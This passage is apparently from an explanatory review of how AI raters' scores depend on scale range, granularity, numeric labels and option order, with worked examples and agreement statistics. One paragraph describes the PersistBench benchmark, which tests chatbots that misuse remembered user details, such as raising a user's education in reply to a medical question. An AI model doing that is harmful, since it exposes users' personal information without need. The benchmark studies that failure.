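In practice, the granularity may have changed as well. The prompts printed in the paper mention decimals only for MT-Bench and SummEval. For the other four test sets, the wording is "a single number". The paper also prints 12 example items with AI scores on the 0–5 range. All four scores for MT-Bench and SummEval have a decimal part, such as 2.6 and 4.1, while all eight for the other test sets are whole numbers. These few examples suggest that the models often gave only whole numbers unless the prompt mentioned decimals. A model that does so can give six different scores on 0–5, 11 on 0–10 and 101 on 0–100.

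The study didn't test a 1–7 range, so it doesn't show how GPT-3.5-Turbo would have rated Alpaca's responses in 2023 if Bansal and colleagues had used a different range.

For a developer, the choice of model matters more than the choice among these ranges. On 0–5, GPT-4o's agreement with the human panel was 0.816 and Mistral's was 0.596, a difference more than four times that between the best and worst ranges. Averaging the ratings of all six models raised agreement to 0.853, higher than any single model achieved.

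### Moving the range up and down

A score range can also shift while the number of points stays the same. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had AI raters judge the coherence of 1,600 news summaries from SummEval using five whole-number scores that ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. People had already rated the summaries, so the human scores were the same for every range.

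The measure was the rank correlation between AI and human scores, which depends only on the order of the summaries. If a rater added 1 to every score when the range moved up by 1, the correlation would not change. For Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, the correlation was 0.468 on a 1–5 scale and 0.313 on a 2–6 scale. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so this drop is stronger evidence of sensitivity to the range than the comparison of 0–5 with 0–10.

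Fujinuma calls this score range bias. It seems to arise partly because models tend to output particular numbers. On a scale of 2 to 6, for example, the smaller Qwen models tended to answer 2 and the Llama models 4.

Models of the same family shared these habits, and Fujinuma used this to reduce the bias with a method called contrastive decoding. A language model produces a score by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the numerals, and normally the rater reports the numeral with the highest probability. In contrastive decoding, a main model and a smaller assistant from the same family both read the same prompt. For each numeral, the program then calculates

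log *p*(main) − *λ* log *p*(assistant)

and reports the numeral with the highest result. The weight *λ* determines how strongly the assistant's preferences count against a numeral. Fujinuma chose it using a tenth of the articles, which he set aside for the purpose.

Suppose the main model gives a probability of 0.40 to a score of 2 and 0.35 to a score of 3. On its own, it would report a 2. The assistant gives 0.60 to the 2 and 0.20 to the 3. With *λ* = 0.5, the result is −0.92 + 0.26 = −0.66 for the 2 and −1.05 + 0.80 = −0.25 for the 3, so the program reports a 3. The main model favors the 2 by less than we'd expect from the family's tendency to give 2s, which suggests that the summary deserved a higher score.

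The subtraction works only if the assistant shares the main model's biases but not its ability to judge quality. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant fits that description because its scores had an average correlation of about zero with the human ones. When Fujinuma used the more capable 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation with human scores on the 1–5 scale fell from 0.470 to 0.282. The better assistant often favoured the right score, so the subtraction made that score less likely to be chosen.

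| Range | Qwen 14B alone | Qwen 14B with 3B assistant | Llama 8B alone | Llama 8B with 1B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.363 |
| 1–5 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.309 | 0.390 |
| 2–6 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
| 3–7 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.344 | 0.375 |

Qwen's average correlation rose from 0.392 to 0.438, a relative gain of 11.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the two unusual ranges, 2–6 and 3–7. The correlation hardly improved on 0–4 and 1–5, so a developer using this model could do just as well by choosing 1–5 and leaving out the assistant.

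Contrastive decoding had a less consistent effect on Llama, raising the correlation on 1–5 and 2–6 but slightly reducing it on the other two ranges. In the paper's text, Llama's average rises from 0.330 to 0.352, which doesn't match the paper's table. Without the assistant, Llama did best on 3–7 and considerably worse on 1–5, so the familiar 1–5 range isn't always the safest choice.

The method needs probabilities from both models, which commercial models don't always provide, and running a second model takes more compute. Fujinuma didn't test any models above 14 billion parameters. Larger models may have less bias to remove, since the bias toward 2 weakened as the Qwen models got bigger.

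### Changing the number of scores

Newer models are still sensitive to the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, on 16 scales. The models rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The scales spanned 3, 5, 11 or 21 whole numbers, with or without negative numbers (such as −5 to +5 or 0 to 10), and either allowed decimals or did not.

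The researchers converted the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in one respect. Changing the length of the range moved a text's score by an average of 0.098, and moved 18.2% of texts into a different third of the scale (low, middle or high). The average change was 0.128 when the models could use only whole numbers and 0.068 when they could use decimals. Rounding explains some of that difference, but it suggests that studies allowing decimals may understate how much the range matters on an ordinary whole-number scale.

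Adding negative numbers had its largest effect on toxicity ratings. With decimals allowed, the models put 12–22% of comments in the top third of the range when it had no negative numbers, and 47–52% when it was centred on 0. The models apparently treated 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the middle of the scale. Schwarz and colleagues' advice to start at zero when measuring the amount of one quality therefore seems to apply to AI raters too.

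Prompts with detailed scoring criteria, which broke toxicity down into insults, threats and so on, left the models about as sensitive to the scale as prompts that simply asked for a score. More reasoning before answering reduced this sensitivity only slightly.

Comparing the whole-number and decimal versions of a range comes closest to testing granularity alone, because the lowest and highest scores stay the same. On average, switching versions moved a score by 0.098 and put 19.2% of texts in a different third. To estimate how much of this comes from rounding, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a rater rounds each one to 0, 0.5 or 1. The average change would be 0.125, and about 17% of texts would move to a different third. Jo and colleagues found an average change of 0.146 on the three-point scales, which is not much more than this estimate.

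On a 21-point scale, rounding should change scores by only 0.0125 on average and move about 2% of texts to a different third. Scores actually changed by 0.078, and 18–20% of texts moved. Rounding clearly can't explain this, but granularity may not be the cause either. The models' output was partly random, and the study did not measure how much scores changed when a model rated a text twice on the same scale. The longer whole-number scales also had labels such as "slightly" and "strongly" for points between the ends and the middle, so the anchors changed along with the granularity. Only the three-point scales had the same anchors in both versions.

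Finer scales also did not clearly bring the models' ratings closer to people's. For film reviews, the correlation with human scores was lowest on the three-point whole-number scales, at 0.87 to 0.90, and reached 0.95 on others. This fits the earlier calculation of the loss from rounding. For political leaning, agreement fell as whole-number scales got longer, but the human labels had only three categories, which favours a three-point scale.

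### A small pilot of five to ten points

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing up the user's education in reply to a medical question. To choose the number of points for an AI rater, the researchers ran a pilot in which DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast rated 30 samples using rubrics with five to ten points. The table shows how often the raters gave exactly the same score, how often they agreed after the researchers grouped scores into broader buckets, how often a majority agreed, and how much the scores varied relative to the length of the scale.

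| Points | Exact agreement | Agreement in buckets | Majority agreement | Normalised variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 55.2% | 89.7% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 46.7% | 100.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 43.3% | 96.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 0.088 |

The five-point scale came first or tied for first on every measure, and Pulipaka and colleagues chose it for the benchmark's two safety tests. But the difference between its 40.0% and the seven-point scale's 33.3% is only two samples out of 30 (12 versus 10). The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 25% to 58% for the five-point scale and 19% to 51% for the seven-point scale.

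The drop to 10% or less with eight and nine points is harder to attribute to chance, but exact agreement nearly always falls as a scale gets longer. Three raters who chose scores at random would all agree 4% of the time with five points and 1% of the time with ten. Two raters whose impressions differ slightly are also more likely to give different scores when the scale has more points. Normalised variation is a fairer comparison, and it was lower for the ten-point rubric (0.088) than for the six-point one (0.095). Nothing in the pilot suggests a steady decline from five points to ten.

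The pilot also measured only whether the AI raters agreed with one another, and three models can agree on a wrong score. In a separate comparison of six candidate raters on a five-point rubric, DeepSeek-R1 matched human scores least often, at 36%. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which the researchers eventually used, matched them 58% of the time but was not in the pilot. The pilot is a reasonable way to choose a rubric for one benchmark, but it's weak evidence that AI raters in general should use five points.

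### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary only the granularity of the scale, with the range and anchors held fixed, when AI raters score AI responses. The three-point scales of Jo and colleagues come closest, but the texts scored were news sentences, reviews and comments, not AI responses. *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on long business tasks, applies its rubrics in three-point and five-point versions, but the two versions also differ in range and in how they describe the points.

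A developer could run this experiment at low cost by having an AI rater score a few hundred responses that people have already rated. The scale would run from 1 to 7, with only the 1 and the 7 defined. One version of the prompt would allow only whole numbers, which gives seven possible scores, and the other would also allow halves, which gives 13. The rater should score every response at least twice with each version, because a difference between the versions means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same version. A third version, with whole numbers from 0 to 6 and the same definitions for the lowest and highest scores, would test the effect of shifting the range while keeping seven scores.

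## Whether AI raters follow the labels or the numbers

A rating prompt attaches labels such as "excellent" to numbers such as 5. Changing the score range alters many models' ratings, so their judgement doesn't depend only on the labels. One likely reason is numerical bias, an AI rater's tendency to produce certain numbers whatever it is scoring.

### From probabilities to a score

An AI rater's probabilities for the possible scores come from numbers called logits. The model calculates one logit for every token it could write next (a token is a small piece of text, such as the numeral 6). The program running the model converts the logits into probabilities, then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

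A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the scores 6, 7 and 5 have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At 0 the program always picks the most probable score, which here is 6.

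A single score throws away most of this information. A developer can keep more of it by calculating the probability-weighted mean:

mean = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + … + 7 × *p*(7)

Here are four invented responses, with no probability on scores below 4:

| Response | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | *p*(6) | *p*(7) | Most likely score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 6 | 6.25 |
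| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 5.75 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 6 | 5.40 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 5 | 5.70 |

A, B and C tie at 6 if the developer takes the most likely score, but their means differ. D also has a higher mean than C, even though its most likely score is lower. And because 7 is not the most likely score for any of the four, a developer who saw only the most likely scores would miss A's 35% chance of a 7.

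The mean pulls scores away from the ends of the scale, since it equals 7 only if the model puts all its probability on 7. It also requires access to the probabilities, though averaging many randomly sampled scores gives roughly the same result. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the mean often adds little, because the reasoning settles the score and nearly all the probability falls on one number. The mean also doesn't remove numerical bias. If a model puts extra probability on 6 for every response, every mean moves towards 6.

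### Before and after alignment training

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, suspected that alignment training causes this bias. Alignment means instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and preference tuning, which trains it on preference data. They compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2) before and after this training. The models rated translations in seven language pairs, corrections of grammatical errors in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of words. Each model scored each item ten times from 0 to 9 at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers averaged the scores.

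They measured the bias by the kurtosis of the scores. To calculate it, we express each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raise the distances to the fourth power, average them and subtract 3. Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and very large when almost all scores are the same and a few are far away.

These are the results for translations from English into German, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48:

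| Model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation with people before | Correlation with people after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The paper's main comparison lists 21.05 for Qwen2 after alignment, the same value as for Llama 3. Two later tables list 4.21 for Qwen2, so 21.05 is probably a copying error.

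After alignment, the models' scores for several language pairs clustered around 8, even though the human scores had different distributions. Sato and colleagues conclude that alignment induces numerical bias. Their figures support this more clearly for grammar, where kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations of model and data, than for translation, where it rose in only 15 of 28. In translation, it rose for Gemma in all seven language pairs but for Qwen2 in just one.

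Kurtosis is also an imperfect measure of the bias. A model that gave half the responses a 5 and the other half a 6 would have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, despite using only two numbers. The models' more varied scores before alignment may also partly reflect a failure to follow the instructions, as the paper acknowledges. In most of the translation tests, alignment improved the correlation with human scores even where it made the scores cluster more.

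The researchers then tried three remedies on the aligned models, using the English–German translations and one set of English grammar corrections. Raising the temperature reduced kurtosis, but no temperature made the models' ratings correlate better with people's ratings than the default settings did.

The second remedy, calibration, gives less weight to scores that the model uses more often than people do. If the model gives an 8 to 60% of items and people give it to 20%, each 8 counts a third as much when the ten scores for an item are averaged. On the translations, calibration cut Mistral's kurtosis from 52.9 to 3.4, but the model's correlation with human scores fell from 0.20 to 0.15. On the grammar corrections, Mistral's correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.30, while Llama's dropped from 0.18 to 0.02. Calibration also needs human scores, and it can't change the result for an item that received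 the same score all ten times, since the weighted average of ten 8s is still 8.

Changing the score range worked best, but the best range differed between models and tasks. Gemma's correlation on the translations rose only from 0.08 to 0.14 with a range of 1 to 100. All three remedies could make the scores more varied without making them much more accurate.

### Asking a model for random numbers

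In August 2026, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, proposed a way to estimate the bias without human scores. They asked a model for a random whole number within the score range, using ten differently worded requests, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each number. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. They then corrected the logits the model produced when rating a response:

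corrected logit of *y* = logit of *y* + *λ* × (log *U* − log *R*(*y*))

*U* is the probability each score would have if all were equally likely, which is 0.2 on a five-point scale, and *R*(*y*) is the probability of *y* when the model picks a random number. The researchers chose the strength of the correction, *λ*, using held-out rated examples, so the full method still needs some human scores.

If a model asked for a random number from 0 to 4 gives 3 a probability of 0.4 and 4 a probability of 0.1, the correction with *λ* = 1 halves the weight of a 3 and doubles the weight of a 4. Say the model rates a response and gives probabilities of 0.2 to a 2, 0.5 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4. Assuming that the 2 needs no correction, these become 0.19, 0.24 and 0.57. The most likely score changes from 3 to 4, and the mean rises from 3.10 to 3.38.

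The five models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Llama and Prometheus, a model built for rating, overused the highest number, Gemma overused both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral overused 1. The pattern changed with the range, and changed considerably when the researchers put the rating instructions before the request for a random number. A developer therefore can't measure a model's bias once and reuse the result for every task.

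With the rating instructions included, the correction raised the models' average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. The gain on sentence similarity came mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Qwen and Mistral, already at about 0.8, hardly changed.

The correction barely improved the models' ratings of AI responses. The models rated the helpfulness of *HelpSteer2* responses from 0 to 4, and their average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.14 with the correction. People gave more 4s than any other score, while all the models except Prometheus gave most responses a 3. They didn't overuse the 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3s even more likely.

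Asato and colleagues blame the models' limited ability, but the labels could also have contributed. In their prompt, a 4 meant that the response "perfectly and comprehensively addresses the user's prompt", and a 3 meant that it succeeded but "could be slightly more comprehensive". Almost any response could be slightly more comprehensive, so a model that applied these labels literally would give mostly 3s even if it had no bias towards the numeral 3.

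### Reversing the scale

Reversing a scale's numbers while keeping its labels can show which of the two a rater follows. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven AI raters score the same texts by the same criteria on a normal scale, where 5 meant "excellent", and a reversed one, where 1 did. They converted each reversed score *s* to 6 − *s*, so a 1 on the reversed scale counted as a 5.

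A rater that follows the labels gives an excellent summary a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed scale, and the two scores match once the reversed one is converted to the normal scale. If a rater ignores the labels and gives a 4 both times, its scores after conversion are 4 and 2.

Some disagreement has nothing to do with the numbers, because models can give different scores to an identical prompt even at a temperature of 0. The researchers therefore ran the normal scale twice and calculated:

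- floor agreement, the share of texts with the same score in both normal runs;
- flip agreement, the share with the same score on the normal and reversed scales, after conversion;
- the deficit, which is floor agreement minus flip agreement.

The raters were Gemma-4-31B, two Qwen3.5 models, gpt-oss-120B, gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4. They scored 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, 2,780 responses from BiGGen-Bench and 960 chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They also scored 620 pairs of responses from JudgeBench and 800 from RewardBench, rating each response in a pair separately. The scale was 1 to 10 for MT-Bench and 1 to 5 for the others.

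None of the 35 combinations of rater and benchmark had a negative deficit, and 30 had one above 0.02. Kim and colleagues chose 0.02 as a threshold for practical importance, not statistical significance. In 25 of those 30 combinations, the deficit's 95% confidence interval was also entirely above zero.

| Rater | Floor agreement, SummEval | Flip agreement, SummEval | Deficit, SummEval | Deficit, MT-Bench |
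|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 | 0.333 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 | 0.272 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 | 0.124 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 | 0.155 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B more than gpt-5.4 on SummEval, although their flip agreement was similar, at 0.808 and 0.819. Gemma almost always repeated its own scores when the scale stayed the same, so the reversal must have caused most of its disagreements. The scores from gpt-5.4 varied more between identical runs, and reversal added only a little to that variation. Its deficit from reversal was a quarter of Gemma's.

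However, a low deficit doesn't make a model a good rater, because a model that gave scores at random would also have a deficit of about zero. On SummEval, Gemma had a larger deficit than gpt-5.4, but its normal scores agreed somewhat better with human scores (rank correlations of 0.394 and 0.331, respectively).

The raters clearly relied on the labels to a large extent. If a rater gave a text the same number on both five-point scales, the scores would match after conversion only when that number was 3. On the ten-point scale, they would never match, because the conversion is 11 − *s* and there is no middle number. Yet flip agreement on MT-Bench was at least 0.50 for all seven raters, even though exact matches are hard with ten points.

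It is less clear what the deficit measures. A scale on which 1 is best is unusual, so a model may sometimes mix up the direction without overusing any particular number. A change from 5 to 4 also lowers exact agreement as much as a change from 5 to 1. To see whether the raters were less consistent with the reversed scale, the researchers ran it twice with gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval. The two reversed runs agreed on 86.6% of scores and the two normal runs on 90.2%, but the normal and reversed runs agreed on only 65.0%. Lower consistency with an unfamiliar scale therefore explains very little of this model's deficit.

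Larger models did not generally do better. The Qwen model with 122 billion parameters had a bigger deficit than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks. The quality being judged mattered more than model size. On SummEval, six of the seven raters had their smallest deficit for consistency, which a rater can check against the source article, and their largest for coherence or relevance. The paper suggests that the numbers affect ratings less when raters can check a criterion against something external, though it notes that safety had large deficits despite fairly explicit criteria.

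### Averaging over both directions

A developer can have each response rated on both scales, convert the reversed score back to the normal scale, and average the two. Suppose a rater's number is always one too high. A response that deserves a 3 gets a 4 on the normal scale. It also gets a 4 on the reversed scale, which converts to 2, so the average is the correct 3. The errors don't cancel at the top of the scale. A response that deserves a 5 gets a 5 on the normal scale, because the rater can't go higher, and a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts to 4, so the average is 4.5.

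Kim and colleagues found that averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of rater and benchmark, and the confidence intervals excluded zero in nine of them. The gains were small; Gemma's rank correlation on SummEval, for example, rose from 0.394 to 0.408. On the three benchmarks that consist of pairs or have known preferences between answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, including from 82.8% to 85.9% for Gemma on RewardBench.

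But two scores are usually better than one, even when they come from the same scale. In an appendix, the researchers compared three ways of using two runs (two normal, two reversed, or one of each) for four open models on five benchmarks. The mixed pair did not clearly beat both of the others in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, which implies that the reversed scale worked better there.

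Averaging over directions is therefore mainly a safeguard for developers who don't know which direction suits their rater. On BiGGen-Bench, the choice of direction changed the top system for two of the seven raters, and gpt-4o-mini's rankings from the two scales had a correlation of only 0.29. Averaging doubles the cost of rating, so a developer with a small budget could instead try both directions on a few hundred responses that people have already rated and keep the better one.

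### The order of the options

The order in which the prompt lists the labeled scores also affects ratings. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), six open models rated chatbot answers, stories and summaries using ten orderings of the same five options. Every number kept its label. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a rater that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time.

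On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. If a prompt lists the scores from 1 to 5, a bias towards the first option lowers the ratings and a bias towards the last raises them. Either could be mistaken for a bias towards certain numbers.

In the reversal test, if 1 means "excellent" and the prompt still lists 1 first, the best label moves from the end of the list to the beginning. Some of the deficit may therefore come from the labels' new position rather than the numbers. An experimenter could separate the two effects by reversing the numbers in half the prompts and, within each half, reversing the list order in half.

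Shuffling the list helped mainly where the bias was strong. Ten readings with different orders agreed better with people than ten readings with the usual order in eight of 12 comparisons, and never did detectably worse. For GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval, the correlation rose by 0.083. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain for models that benefited.

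Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the position bias by about a third. Such examples may therefore reduce position bias as well as explain the labels.

Xu and colleagues also report that averaging over shuffled lists changed which of four responses scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since ten nearly identical ratings in the usual order often leave two responses tied, while an average over ten different orders seldom does. That would explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any position bias, still changed its top response for 21% to 38% of prompts.

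If a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the qualities also matters. When Qwen3.5-9B rated summaries on a five-point scale, moving one quality up or down the list changed that quality's average score by as much as 0.8 points. Developers who collect helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores in one prompt should at least keep the order the same throughout.

### Scores near the middle and at the top

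Biases of this kind can raise some scores and lower others. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave GPT-5 and other models 597 drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). There were about 100 drawings for each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Psychologists call this pull towards the middle of the scale "central tendency".

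Any rater who makes mistakes will make some toward the middle of the scale, because a wrong score for a drawing worth 0 can only be too high. However, 34.0% of GPT-5's scores erred toward the middle, compared with 25.6% for an image model trained on drawings that people had scored, which suggests that ordinary inaccuracy doesn't fully explain GPT-5's errors.

GPT-5 seems not to have distinguished drawings that deserved a 4 from those that deserved a 5, at least by the clinicians' standard. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. A rater that could tell the two groups apart would give more 5s to the better group, even if its cut-off for a 5 were very high. This counts against the researchers' argument that GPT-5 can identify excellent drawings but avoids the top score. They cite the 26 drawings as evidence that it was able to give a 5.

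Giving GPT-5 thirty example drawings with scores raised the share of 5s it scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s it scored correctly rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical terms from the prompt, in case they made the model cautious, reduced the share of 5s scored correctly to 5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may learn from human preference data to avoid extreme scores, but the experiment didn't test this.

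Models often rate their confidence in their own answers near the top of the scale. All five models in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reported very high confidence in a large share of their answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and their stated confidence usually exceeded their accuracy.

Even confidence scores can cluster below the maximum. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models reported their confidence on a scale of 0 to 1. About 30% of the values were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models' scores on a scale of 0 to 100 cluster around a few round numbers. Applying the same correction to every AI score, such as adding a point, would therefore improve some ratings and worsen others.

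### GPT-3.5-Turbo's 5s and 6s

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave mostly 5s and 6s and very few 7s, possibly because it followed the label, under which a 7 was only for a response the rater could not think how to improve. The models that rated *HelpSteer2* responses likewise gave most of them one step below the top score, which was labeled as perfect. The reversal test also suggests that models base most of their scores on the labels, though it used much newer models.

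Numerical bias is plausible too. GPT-3.5-Turbo had gone through alignment training, and the aligned models that Sato and colleagues studied often gave scores around 8 on a scale of 0 to 9, which is also just below the top. But those models were smaller and were rating translations. The numbers a model overuses depend on the model, the task and the range, so the frequent 8s in that experiment don't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo would overuse 5 or 6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

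Central tendency would explain the shortage of 7s, but it would explain the position of the peak less well, since the middle of the scale is 4. Option order probably mattered least, because the prompt defined only the two ends and didn't list seven labels. It's also possible that Alpaca's short responses were similar in quality and mostly deserved a 5 or a 6, in which case bias isn't needed to explain the model's scores.

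Bansal and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations, and the later experiments used other models. Rating the same responses on a reversed scale would distinguish between the first two. If 1 meant perfect and 7 meant useless, a model that followed the labels would change its 5s and 6s to 3s and 2s, while a model that simply overused 5 and 6 would keep giving them, even though they would now mean that the responses were fairly poor.

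Checking the probability the model assigned to each score would also help. If 7 was often nearly as probable as 6, as it is for response A in the invented table, a small change in the prompt could have produced many more 7s. If 7 had almost no probability, the model judged nearly all the responses clearly short of perfect. Either test would have to use the 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, since a newer model could behave differently with the same prompt.

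## Measuring agreement when most scores are high

GPT-3.5-Turbo gave many 5s and 6s, and its scores were on average within a point of a human consensus score. But when nearly all scores are high, two raters can be this close without telling good responses from bad ones, and only some measures of agreement show this.

### Definitions

Exact agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same score. The mean absolute difference is the average distance between their scores. If two raters give 7 and 5 to one response and 4 and 4 to another, their mean absolute difference is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The correlation between two raters is 1 even if one always scores a point below the other, so it doesn't reflect differences in leniency.

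Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, compares exact agreement with the agreement we'd expect from two raters who score independently of each other but keep their usual share of each score:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. To get the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, we multiply the two raters' shares of scores at each point of the scale and add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

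Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Each disagreement has a cost, usually the squared distance between the scores, so a 7 against a 5 costs four times as much as a 7 against a 6:

weighted *κ* = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected from independent raters)

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa but works with any number of raters and with missing scores. It calculates the disagreement expected by chance from all the raters' scores pooled together, instead of keeping each rater's shares separate. The user chooses how much each difference between two scores counts, so a report that gives an alpha should also state that choice.

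The intraclass correlation divides the variation in scores into three parts:

ICC = (variance between responses) / (variance between responses + variance between raters + error variance)

The variance between raters comes from differences in leniency. Some versions of the ICC leave it out, which can change the result a lot. In an invented example from Tinsley and Weiss (1975), *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, three judges score ten counsellors on a nine-point scale. The second judge always scores two points higher than the first, and the third always scores two points higher than the second. The ICC is 1.00 if leniency doesn't count as error and 0.36 by the formula above. (Tinsley and Weiss get 0.18 with an older formula that doesn't estimate the raters' variance separately.) They recommend leaving leniency out when decisions rest on the average of the same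 set of raters, and counting it when different raters score different responses. Most preference data are collected the second way.

| Measure | Question it answers | Effect of adding points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often do two raters give the same score? | Falls |
| Mean absolute difference | How far apart are their scores? | Grows with the score range, unless divided by it |
| Correlation | Do their scores rise and fall together? | Rises slightly, then levels off |
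| Kappa | How far does exact agreement exceed chance? | Usually falls |
| Weighted kappa | How much smaller are the disagreements than chance would produce? | Changes little with squared distances |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, for any number of raters | Depends on the chosen cost |
| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variation comes from the responses? | Rises slightly, then levels off |

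Unweighted kappa suits short scales best, because it gives no credit for the near misses that are common on a 100-point slider.

### Two sets of 100 responses

Suppose raters A and B both score two sets of 100 responses, and we record only whether each response gets the top score. In the high-scoring set, nearly every response gets the top score, while in the mixed set about half do.

| | High-scoring set | Mixed set |
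|---|---|---|
| Both give the top score | 85 | 45 |
| Only A does | 7 | 7 |
| Only B does | 6 | 6 |
| Neither does | 2 | 42 |
| Exact agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 84% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.74 |

In the high-scoring set, A gives the top score to 92 responses and B to 91. If they scored independently, they would both give it 0.92 × 0.91 = 83.7% of the time and both withhold it 0.08 × 0.09 = 0.7% of the time, for an expected agreement of 84.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.870 − 0.8444)/(1 − 0.8444) = 0.16. In the mixed set, A gives the top score to 52% of responses and B to 51%, so the expected agreement is 50.0%, and the same observed agreement of 87% gives a kappa of 0.74.

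The difference is clear in the lower scores. In the high-scoring set, A and B gave 17 lower scores in total, and only 4 (two from each rater) matched the other rater's. In the mixed set, 84 of 97 matched.

A kappa based on so few lower scores is also very imprecise. If A had given lower scores to 8 responses at random and B to 9, they would have marked down two or more of the same responses about 15% of the time. If both had given the top score to the two responses they both marked down, exact agreement would still be 87%, but kappa would be −0.07.

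Oddly, kappa can also rise when one rater is more lenient than the other. Suppose that in all 13 disagreements in the high-scoring set, A gave the top score and B did not. Kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.21, because raters who give the top score at different rates are expected to agree less often by chance.

### Is the low kappa a flaw?

In *High agreement but low Kappa*, Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) treated results like the one for the high-scoring set as a paradox, and statisticians have argued about it since.

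The case against kappa is that it can fall even when raters are just as accurate. Suppose two raters each judge correctly, 93% of the time, whether a response deserves the top score, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on average on 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of the responses in any set. If 52% of the responses deserve the top score, the raters will on average produce the counts in the mixed set, and if 98% do, they will produce the counts in the high-scoring set. Kappa is 0.74 for the mixed set and 0.16 for the high-scoring set.

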